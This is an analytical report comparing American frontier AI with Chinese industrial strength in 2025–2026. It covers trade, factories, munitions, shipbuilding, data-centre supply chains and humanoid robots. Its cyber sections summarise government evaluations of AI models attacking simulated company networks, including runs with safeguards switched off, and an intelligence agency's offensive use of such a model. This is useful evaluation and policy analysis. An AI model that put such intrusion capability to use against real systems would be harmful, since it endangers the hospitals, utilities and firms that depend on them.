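In 2025 China sold the world about $1.2 trillion more in goods than it bought, the largest surplus any country has recorded. Exports to the United States fell by about 20 percent, but total exports still grew as Chinese companies found buyers in South-East Asia, Africa and Europe. According to Chinese official figures, trade contributed 1.6 percentage points of the year's 5 percent growth. Even the highest estimate of AI's recent contribution to American growth is a little lower.

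But a trade surplus is a less direct measure of strength than a count of ships, because it rises both when a country exports more and when its people buy less from abroad. China's imports hardly grew in 2025, so part of the record surplus reflects weak demand at home.

### Price wars and weak demand

Household spending makes up about 40 percent of China's economy, compared with 68 percent of America's, so much of what Chinese factories make has to be used for investment or sold abroad. Wright (2026) argues in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that Beijing is finding it harder to raise growth through bank lending and government spending, and that the economy therefore depends far more on exports than it used to.

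When companies can make more than they can sell at a profit, they often keep producing anyway. Suppose a car factory has fixed costs of $300 million a year, and each car needs $12,000 of parts and labour. At 100,000 cars a year, each car costs $15,000. If the factory can sell only 50,000 cars and rivals have pushed the price down to $14,000, it loses $200 million. Stopping production would lose it more, because it would still owe the $300 million, so it keeps going for as long as a bank or a city government covers the losses. Its rivals do the same, which keeps prices low.

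This seems to have happened in electric cars, where CSIS reports that total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024 even as production soared. Local governments, which award most of the state support, each have reason to protect their own carmaker. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that the number of unprofitable "zombie" companies is still rising. Falling prices also reduce measured value added, so a price war makes Chinese industry look smaller in dollars than in cars or tonnes produced.

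Overcapacity weakens China's economy, because the money that keeps loss-making factories open could have gone to better companies or to households. But it doesn't necessarily make China weaker abroad. Low prices have helped Chinese companies drive out foreign competitors, and buyers who lose their other suppliers become easier for China to threaten.

Foreign governments are starting to resist Chinese exports. The European Union has charged extra duties of up to 35.3 percent on Chinese electric cars since 2024, and Miller reports that Brussels is considering tighter restrictions under its proposed Industrial Accelerator Act. Washington's overcapacity tariffs may follow in 2027. A 10 percent fall in China's trade surplus would equal about half a percent of its GDP. That is several times the direct loss Capital Economics expects for the United States from a 10 percent fall in AI spending. China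 has so far found new customers whenever one market has closed, but finding them would be much harder if several closed at once.

Weak household spending also hurts China's AI companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu pay for data centres largely with profits from online shopping and advertising, and their combined free cash flow turned negative in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's founder has said the company "simply can't afford to train the largest models."

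### America's factories after a year of tariffs

The Trump administration also wanted more factories, and it has little to show for the effort so far. Brookings' *Making America great again?*, an assessment of Trump's China strategy after its first year, found no sustained growth on any of its four main measures of manufacturing:

| Measure | Result in Trump's first year back | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
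| Factory jobs | Down about 58,000 since January 2025 | – |
| Spending on factory construction | $18.6 billion a month, with no upward trend | A peak of $20.8 billion under Biden |
| Share of factory capacity in use | 74 to 76 percent | Companies usually expand above 80 to 82 percent |
| Manufacturing output | Below its 2017 average | – |

American companies spend $18.6 billion a month building factories, or about $220 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of what they are investing in AI. The comparison leaves out the machines inside the factories, but it does show that American business is betting more on AI than on industrial output.

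The White House points to promises of investment, including about $5.75 trillion from foreign governments. Brookings found that many are vague or not binding. Japan promised $550 billion, but Japanese officials expect only 1 or 2 percent of it to be direct investment in shares, with the rest in loans and guarantees. South Korea can spread $200 billion of its $350 billion over ten years and refuse individual projects. Some promises have led to construction, most clearly at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which broke ground on its third Arizona factory in April 2025.

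One year is a short test, because a new factory can take three to five years to plan and build. Tariffs may still bring some production back. But they also make imported parts and machines more expensive for American manufacturers, and companies are reluctant to build when the rates keep changing. At a meeting of senior executives at Yale in September 2025, 62 percent said they had no plans to invest more in American manufacturing or infrastructure.

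Later figures show little sign of a turnaround. According to The National Memo's analysis of the third quarter of 2026, investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and investment in equipment other than computers has barely grown in two years. Both categories include much more than factories, so a few industries could be growing without affecting the totals much, but a broad revival of manufacturing would probably show up.

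### If AI's effects come late

Electricity is the classic example of the delay that Ding describes. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity can even fall at first. Suppose a company with 100 workers moves ten of them from production to reorganising its work around AI. Its output drops by 10 percent for two years, during which AI appears to have made the company less productive, and then rises to 30 percent above the original level.

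With a delay like this, current American productivity figures would understate the eventual level, and the low ratio of AI revenue to investment would be temporary. AI's measured contribution to growth, which now comes mostly from building data centres, would later come from using them. China's figures might improve too. Its AI developers have little revenue, but its factories could benefit from their models, and those gains would be counted as manufacturing output.

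A delay in AI's productivity gains would not change the figures for ships, batteries and robots, which count things that already exist. Nor can a delay explain weak results indefinitely. If AI will decide the contest within a few years, productivity should rise soon, at least in software and other work that AI already does well. Today's productivity figures are easier to reconcile with gains that take decades.

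The length of the delay also affects what the United States gets for its money. The fibre-optic cable laid before the internet bubble burst in 2000 carried traffic for decades, although many of its investors lost heavily. But AI chips become outdated in about five years. If the large gains arrive in the mid-2030s, American companies will have to replace most of their current chips to benefit, though the buildings and power lines should still be useful.

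## Which has counted for more in military power?

Industrial output has so far counted for more than frontier AI in the wars of the 2020s, because armies have used up shells, drones and missiles faster than most countries can make them. AI has mostly helped armies to find targets. The next war may be different, because the first model able to break into a whole simulated company network without help appeared only in April 2026, and such models have not been tested in a war between major powers.

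### Mythos and the White House

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public because it thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Ferguson notes that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system used for firewalls, and several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access. Most of them used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios.

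The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set Mythos a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model. The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

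The White House reacted quickly, even though the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Dario Amodei on 17 April, and that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model. On 2 June Trump signed a version of the order he had postponed in May. Its reviews of AI models are voluntary and start 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

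Ten days later the government went much further. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a related model with extra protections, to the public. Three days after that release, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to both Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5. This is better evidence that officials believe in AI's military value than any slogan, because the order made an American company lose customers, including some in allied countries. It doesn't show that the belief is right, since governments also tightly control nerve agents, which have not decided any major war.

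American agencies already use such models for attack as well as defence. The NSA uses Mythos in offensive operations, and about half a dozen Anthropic engineers are helping to adapt it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Nobody outside the government knows what the agency has achieved with it. Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations online, received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is building systems that let operators switch between models, including foreign ones. The command doesn't expect any one lab to stay ahead for long, so this is a sensible precaution.

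### A harder network

By December AISI had built a much more secure simulated network, called Zero Energy, with strict access controls, protected internal traffic, automated defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

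The task was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defender responded to alarms. Some standard Windows protections were off because they worked poorly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.

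Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, though he said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

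The test is better evidence about attacks on ports, power companies and hospitals than about attacks on missile submarines. Classified military networks are separate from the internet, so getting inside is often the hardest part, and the setup error let the models skip much of that work. An attacker in wartime also has to make a system fail at a chosen moment, which is harder than gaining control of it at some point.

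Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168 and took about 15 hours. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would cost $1.68 million, less than half the price of one Patriot interceptor missile. Real attacks would cost more and fail more often, but if only one in a hundred of those attempts worked, the attacker would be inside 100 networks.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Mythos had made more limited discoveries earlier in the year, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)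 found that they affected no system in use.

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of US national security systems, which include military command networks and weapons, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the AI companies' newer discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. But in a joint statement the same day, US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

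A country that could secretly read its enemy's orders would have an enormous advantage, as Britain did after breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. But Britain hid its success until the 1970s. China already knows that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in cryptography, even if it does not know what they are, and it can adopt post-quantum cryptography too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

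Equipment will take longer to fix than software. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA warned some security features built into hardware may be impossible to update after purchase. If radios or missiles already in service have these weaknesses, they could remain vulnerable for years, and a country that can manufacture replacements quickly would be safe sooner.

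### Finding targets faster

The best-documented military use of AI is in targeting. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in an American army corps could match a targeting operation that had needed about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Aviv Kochavi, Israel's former military chief, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had once produced 50 a year.

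American forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war with Iran. According to a Financial Times report that Ferguson quotes, the Pentagon says they struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance in the campaign. He is probably right to be cautious, because nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit without AI. A faster process can also produce mistakes faster, and the Financial Times gave the bombing of a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as an example of this danger.

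AI-assisted targeting was also not an effective counter to Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran achieved mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and some mines. Iran has no frontier AI and relatively little industry, but it does have a long coast beside a narrow strait, so neither theory of national power explains its success well.

Intelligence agencies may gain more from AI than targeting officers do, but outsiders have little evidence either way. Miller wrote in the Financial Times that the $9 billion chip order would give American intelligence more computing power than many of China's leading AI companies have.

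### How long would the missiles last?

An army that finds targets faster also uses up its weapons faster. If it uses more than its factories make, its stock will last for

days of supply = stock ÷ (daily use − daily output)

Suppose a country has 3,000 missiles, fires 150 a day and makes 10 a day. Its stock shrinks by 140 a day and runs out after about 21 days. The table changes one number at a time.

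| Change | Days of supply |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Factories make 20 a day instead of 10 | 23 |
| Factories make 100 a day | 60 |
| The country starts with 6,000 missiles | 43 |
| Better accuracy halves daily use to 75 | 46 |
| Faster targeting doubles daily use to 300 | 10 |

Doubling output makes the missiles last only two days longer, because the factories were supplying so little of what the army used. Output becomes decisive as it approaches daily use, and at 150 a day the missiles never run out. Better accuracy helps this country more than any realistic increase in production would. AI could therefore lengthen or shorten the time an army can keep fighting, depending on whether it saves missiles or finds more targets. In practice, commanders ration their weapons long before they run out, so the first sign of a shortage would be attacks they decide not to make.

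Stocks of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, can take years to rebuild. CNN reported that during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces fired 100 to 150 interceptors from THAAD, a system that defends against ballistic missiles. That was about a quarter of the US supply. The Pentagon expected to receive 12 new ones that year, and at that rate replacing 150 would take more than 12 years.

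But the factory could make about 96 interceptors a year, so deliveries were slow partly because the Pentagon had ordered so few. In January 2026 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, agreed to raise capacity to 400 a year over several years. At that rate, it could replace 150 interceptors in under five months. A rich country can end this kind of shortage by spending more, if it starts several years before the war.

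Ferguson writes that in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States ran down "an alarmingly large proportion" of its stocks of certain weapons, which will take many months to replace. He calls this a serious munitions crisis that is weakening American deterrence. China's economy is far larger than Iran's, so a war over Taiwan would probably use up the same weapons faster.

### Shells and drones in Ukraine

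Production has had far more time to matter in Ukraine, where Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated that Russia was firing about 10,000 artillery shells a day and making about 250,000 a month, or roughly 8,200 a day. With a stock of two million shells, for example, it could have kept firing at that rate for about three years, compared with 200 days without new production.

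Ukraine was short of shells and was firing about 2,000 a day. The United States and Europe could together make about 1.2 million a year for it, or 3,300 a day, so a lack of factories does not fully explain the shortage. Congress had held up American aid for months, and production helps an ally only if politicians agree to send what the factories make.

Even with five times as many shells as Ukraine, Russia advanced slowly. It captured about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, or 0.7 percent of Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Minefields and fortifications were part of the reason, and drones were much of the rest. Ukraine's government says the country made 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the government planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small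 drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

Ukraine's drones are good evidence for the industrial theory's claim that production volume matters, because they became important only when workshops could make them by the million. They are weaker evidence that the larger industrial economy wins, because Ukraine kept pace with Russia in drones with an economy about a tenth the size. It did so by assembling cheap parts, many of them from China, with money from its allies.

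### Shipyards and a war at sea

China's advantage looks greatest in shipbuilding. US naval intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese shipyards could build about 23 million tons of ships a year and American yards less than 100,000 tons, a ratio of more than 230 to one. Most of that capacity is for cargo ships, which don't need a destroyer's radars or weapons, so the ratio greatly overstates China's advantage in warships.

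The Pentagon counts more than 370 ships and submarines in China's navy, against about 295 in the American fleet. American warships are larger on average and carry more missiles in total. Ferguson cites Lieutenant General Stephen Sklenka of the Marine Corps, who now calls China a peer in numbers of surface ships, ballistic missiles and drones. Ferguson thinks China still clearly lags in quality.

The trend favours China, because American yards have been delivering about 1.2 attack submarines a year while the navy wants two. But a large warship takes years to build, so the outcome of a war lasting a few months would depend mainly on ships already at sea and on how quickly each side could repair them. China has many more docks and shipyard workers for repairs, although its main yards are within range of American missiles.

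### What Taiwan war games leave out

The best-known public war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which CSIS published in January 2023, suggests that missile stocks would matter more than factories. CSIS ran the game 24 times. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion, but the Americans typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft. They fired about 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, and used up all of their roughly 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. Factories could not have replaced the anti-ship missiles in time, because each took about two years to make.

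CSIS also ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and published the results in 2025. A blockade could last for months, and fuel would run short first. Without new deliveries, Taiwan's natural gas would last about ten days, its coal about seven weeks and its oil about twenty weeks. In these games, merchant ships and their naval escorts mattered as much as missiles.

AI plays almost no part in the 2023 game, but in 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating teams of such experts. The models' decisions broadly resembled the experts' but were sometimes more aggressive. The study tested whether AI gives sound advice in a crisis, not whether it would help a country win. The models it used are also several generations old.

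War games cannot settle which theory is right, because their designers decide in advance how well each weapon works. Designers know roughly how many anti-ship missiles the United States has and how far they fly, but nobody knows how many Chinese command systems an advanced AI model could disable on the first day of a war. A cautious designer therefore leaves such attacks out, which may make munitions look more important than they are.

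The Pentagon has tried to combine AI with large numbers of machines for a war of this kind. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to put thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems into service by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. American companies write excellent software for drones, but the programme also needed manufacturers that could build them quickly.

### How long does a cyber advantage last?

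A missile can still work after years in a warehouse, but a hacking technique loses its value when the target's owner repairs the flaw it exploits, and using the technique may reveal the flaw. Defenders now have AI too, and two British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

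Repairs may not come fast enough. Suppose a country's important systems contain 1,000 flaws that an advanced model could exploit, and defenders fix half of those remaining each month. After six months, about 16 are left. That would be a great improvement if the flaws are scattered among ordinary offices, but not if one is in the system that runs the electricity grid. Naveen Krishnan, whom Ferguson quotes, similarly argues that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender has to fix them all. Ferguson expects attackers to have the advantage in the short run, though it may later return to defenders.

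In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Many of these companies sell security products, but British figures suggest the danger is real. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be because victims have become better at recognising such attacks.

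Rivals are also catching up. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 5 months behind on individual tasks but further behind on whole simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Haigh expects open models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. A half-year cyber advantage would help only a country that was at war, or willing to start one, during those months.

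Past cyberattacks have also had short-lived effects. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including many that Ukraine's forces used. Ukraine switched to Starlink and other systems and kept fighting. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. But these attacks took teams of experts months or years to prepare, and each had one main target. AI might let a country attack thousands of targets at once, which would be much harder to recover from.

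The AI theory's best answer to the evidence from Ukraine is that a cyberattack could decide a short war over Taiwan before either side's factories had replaced any lost ships. It could do so by keeping China's landing force in port, or American tanker aircraft on the ground, for two weeks. This is a narrower version of the decisive-advantage argument because it requires only a temporary failure, not permanent superiority. The attacker would probably have to break in before the war and stay hidden. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had hidden in American power, water and transport systems this way, and the hackers did so without the best AI models.

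A commander couldn't rely on such an attack, though. The attacker cannot rehearse it on the real systems without risking discovery, and may not learn until the day of the attack that the enemy has replaced a server. Both countries would therefore want full missile stocks even if they expected the attack to work.

### When guidance becomes cheap

Large numbers of weapons are worth little if most of them miss. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, often because of jamming. AI can help by steering a drone for the last part of its flight after the pilot loses contact. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army using 100,000 drones a month would score about 75,000 hits instead of 15,000. Without the guidance, it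 would need 500,000 drones a month to score as many.

The software behind the fivefold gain has little to do with frontier AI, so the gain supports the AI theory less than it seems to. The software consists of small image-recognition models that run on inexpensive chips inside the drone, and both Russia and Ukraine use them. Both armies have also avoided jamming without AI, by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables.

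When only one side has good guidance, it can defeat a much larger number of drones. Once both have it, an army with twice as many drones again gets about twice as many hits. A lead in software could still help for a few weeks at a time, as each side adapts to the other's jamming. Over a longer war, cheap guidance would favour the country that can build more drones, which is currently China.

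## How far do AI and industry depend on each other?

Frontier AI runs in data centres, which are industrial products like ships and missiles. American companies design the most valuable parts and buy many of the others abroad, including some from China. Chinese manufacturers expect AI to make their factories more productive and their robots more useful.

### Inside a data centre

The table shows who makes the main parts. The memory shares come from Goujon and colleagues. The battery figure comes from *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which lobbies for tariffs.

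| Part | Purpose | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Do the calculations | American companies design most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds the chips data fast enough to keep them busy | South Korea about 85%, the United States about 15% |
| Optical transceivers | Turn electrical signals into light, which carries data between servers | China about two-thirds |
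| Large transformers | Lower the voltage of electricity from the grid | Canada, Mexico and South Korea are the largest suppliers to the US |
| Batteries | Keep servers running when the grid fails | China supplied 59% of American lithium-ion imports in 2025 |
| Cooling equipment | Removes heat | American, European and Japanese companies such as Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Daikin |

Electrical equipment accounts for less than a tenth of a data centre's cost, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China*, but the centre cannot open without it. Before 2020, American buyers waited 24 to 30 months for a large transformer. Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* reports that the wait can now reach five years, although companies want to finish an AI data centre in under 18 months. Partly because of these waits, nearly half of planned American projects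 faced delay or cancellation in spring 2026.

A company with $6 billion of chips that last five years loses about $100 million of their value for every month they sit without power. That loss explains a delivery described in Rzeczpospolita's *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*, in which Hitachi Energy flew two transformers, each weighing more than 80 tonnes, from Poland to Chicago.

China's share of the electrical equipment is harder to determine. American imports of high-power Chinese transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025. Yet the Coalition for a Prosperous America finds that China's direct share of all transformer imports fell from 27 to 10 percent. These findings can both be true because total imports grew quickly and the first counts only high-power transformers. The direct share also leaves out Chinese parts in transformers imported from other countries.

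In late August 2026 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign grid equipment and gave the Energy Department authority to regulate its purchase, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026). Using that authority against Chinese suppliers would make American data centres safer from a cutoff but slower to build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie already estimates a 15 percent shortage of power transformers. The administration is also considering restrictions on Chinese optical transceivers, and Neil Shah of Counterpoint, a market research firm, thinks Western companies could not replace the largest Chinese suppliers within 12 to 24 months.

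AI spending may bring some of this industry back. Wood Mackenzie expects American data-centre owners to spend up to $65 billion on power-generation equipment by 2030, compared with $2.6 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026). Orders on that scale give manufacturers good reason to build factories in America, but these will open too late for many of the data centres now waiting.

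### Seven times the compute, a tenth of the new electricity

According to Dan Wang's comparisons for the Hoover Institution, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but China has added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States since 2020.

China's lead over the United States in electricity supply is smaller than its lead in generating capacity, which is the most that power stations can produce at one moment. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, whose average output is well below their maximum. A thousand gigawatts of solar panels that average 15 percent of their maximum output supply 150 gigawatts, while nuclear plants of the same capacity might supply 900.

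Goujon and colleagues adjust for this by estimating how much reliable electricity each country could spare for data centres by 2030. China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. But Huawei's best system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 to do the same work, so with Chinese chips that electricity would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts would with Nvidia hardware. That would still be enough to match American compute in 2030.

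China can't use its electricity advantage for AI without chips. A country with enough chips for 15 gigawatts of data centres and enough electricity for 110 can run only 15 gigawatts, and building more power stations won't raise that number. China's electricity has therefore done little for its AI so far, and the compute gap is a better guide to what Chinese labs can do.

Chips could become less scarce in China fairly soon. Goujon and colleagues calculate that Chinese factories could make the processors for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions, and for more than 6 million on optimistic ones. The higher figure is close to the number of Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to September 2025. However, each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and American rules ban its sale to China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT aimed to start mass production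 in 2026 but has not yet shown that it can make enough.

The US and China could also each disrupt chipmaking by limiting supplies. Chinese chip factories need spare parts and repairs from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, which the Match Act would restrict. Those toolmakers need magnets, tungsten and molybdenum, which China could withhold in return.

### AI's bill for phone makers

The AI boom has already taken supplies from other industries. The research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and multiyear contracts together tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). Some of those contracts are presumably for other uses, so AI's own share may be below half. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026) reports that IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028 and that some cloud companies have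 secured memory until 2030 or 2031.

The shortage hurts phone makers. IDC forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise 28.7 percent in 2026, to $586, and that shipments will fall 14 percent. Shipments of phones under $200 could fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. China accounted for 47 percent of the world's smartphone exports in 2023, so its factories will probably lose far more of this work than American factories.

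Chinese memory makers gain, though. As Korean and American companies moved production to high-bandwidth memory for AI, prices rose for the ordinary memory that the Chinese company CXMT sells. CXMT's share of world capacity for DRAM, the main type of working memory, has grown from 10 to more than 16 percent since 2024. American spending on data centres is therefore helping to pay for the expansion of a company that wants to end China's dependence on foreign memory.

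### What do factories gain from AI?

AI can help factories find defects, predict breakdowns and plan production. The same percentage gain in manufacturing output would help China's economy more, because manufacturing makes up a larger share of it. If AI raised manufacturing value added by 4 percent in both countries, Chinese GDP would rise by about 1 percent and American GDP by about 0.4 percent.

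Independent measurements of these gains in Chinese plants are scarce. China's industry ministry has published a directory of more than 560 industrial uses of 5G networks, many of them involving automation, but the directory provides little evidence about productivity. Companies make more specific claims. An engineer at Robot++, a Zhejiang company, told Global Times that its wall-climbing robots can grind and inspect a large storage tank in four days, while workers need 15 to 30 (*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The robots grip the steel with magnets and need no scaffolding, so much of the time saved may have nothing to do with AI.

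The better evidence comes from the United States and is rather discouraging. Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied Census data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell at first in firms that adopted AI, although early adopters later grew faster. Chinese factories may do better with newer tools, and the AI Plus programme is based on the assumption that they will, but nobody has shown this yet.

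### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot needs good motors and joints, which factories supply, and AI software that can handle unfamiliar tasks. Chinese companies have largely solved the manufacturing problem. They shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Counterpoint estimates that companies shipped more than 38,000 worldwide in those nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

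Other counts differ. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites IDC's count of more than 19,000 Chinese humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, which implies about 5,400 from other countries. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global, which has a similar number for China but only about 600 for all other countries. A Chinese industry committee counted 40,000 Chinese humanoids in the same six months. The sources evidently disagree about what qualifies as a humanoid, but all of them put China far ahead.

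Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to shops, amusement parks and public transport, and describes industrial and warehouse projects as mostly experimental. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026. Unitree has sold thousands to researchers. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 percent of shipments went to "industrial and commercial" users, but that category could include robots that greet visitors at theme parks.

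China's economic planning agency has warned of a bubble in the humanoid robot industry, which has more than 140 manufacturers. Some of them are profitable. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in nine months. Sales to laboratories and theme parks can support a few companies, but 140 would need a much larger market, and factories will provide one only if the software improves.

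American companies, by contrast, struggle to build robots cheaply without Chinese parts. Goujon and colleagues cite Morgan Stanley's estimate that replacing every Chinese part in Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. Better software might justify some of that difference, but it would have to be much better if a Chinese competitor could sell almost three robots for the same money.

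### Two sets of robot controls

Both governments restricted trade in robots in 2026. On 28 July the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced mobile robots and power inverters with remote connections to a list of equipment that it considers a security risk. New models of listed equipment generally cannot get the approval they need for sale in the United States. Companies can keep selling models that the FCC has already approved (The Hacker News, *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks*, 2026), and the Pentagon can grant exceptions.

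The rule covers robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them. It exempts the fixed arms that do most of the work in automated factories, so American manufacturers can keep importing them. The rule also covers robot vacuum cleaners, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Household robots were a security concern because an outsider had gained access to thousands of foreign-made ones in American homes.

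Robots from allied countries also count as foreign. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a robot counts as American only if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. A company that assembles a robot in Texas from $40,000 of parts must therefore spend more than $26,000 of that on American parts. The threshold rises to 75 percent, or $30,000, in 2029. The rule protects American robot makers from Chinese competition but also discourages them from using the cheapest motors and joints.

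China announced its own controls on 30 November. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for legged robots that meet any of several criteria (Global Times, 2026). These include weighing at least 80 kilograms with batteries, moving at 20 kilometres an hour, and working at −30°C. Another criterion is radio or satellite communication, which could cover almost any robot with a wireless connection if officials read it broadly. But the robot maker UBTech says the rules will not directly affect its business.

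The controls on parts and know-how may matter more. A joint needs a licence if it produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight. Beijing will also control four kinds of software and ten technologies for legged robots, including hand design and swarm coordination. This could stop Chinese companies from teaching foreign partners how to make better robots.

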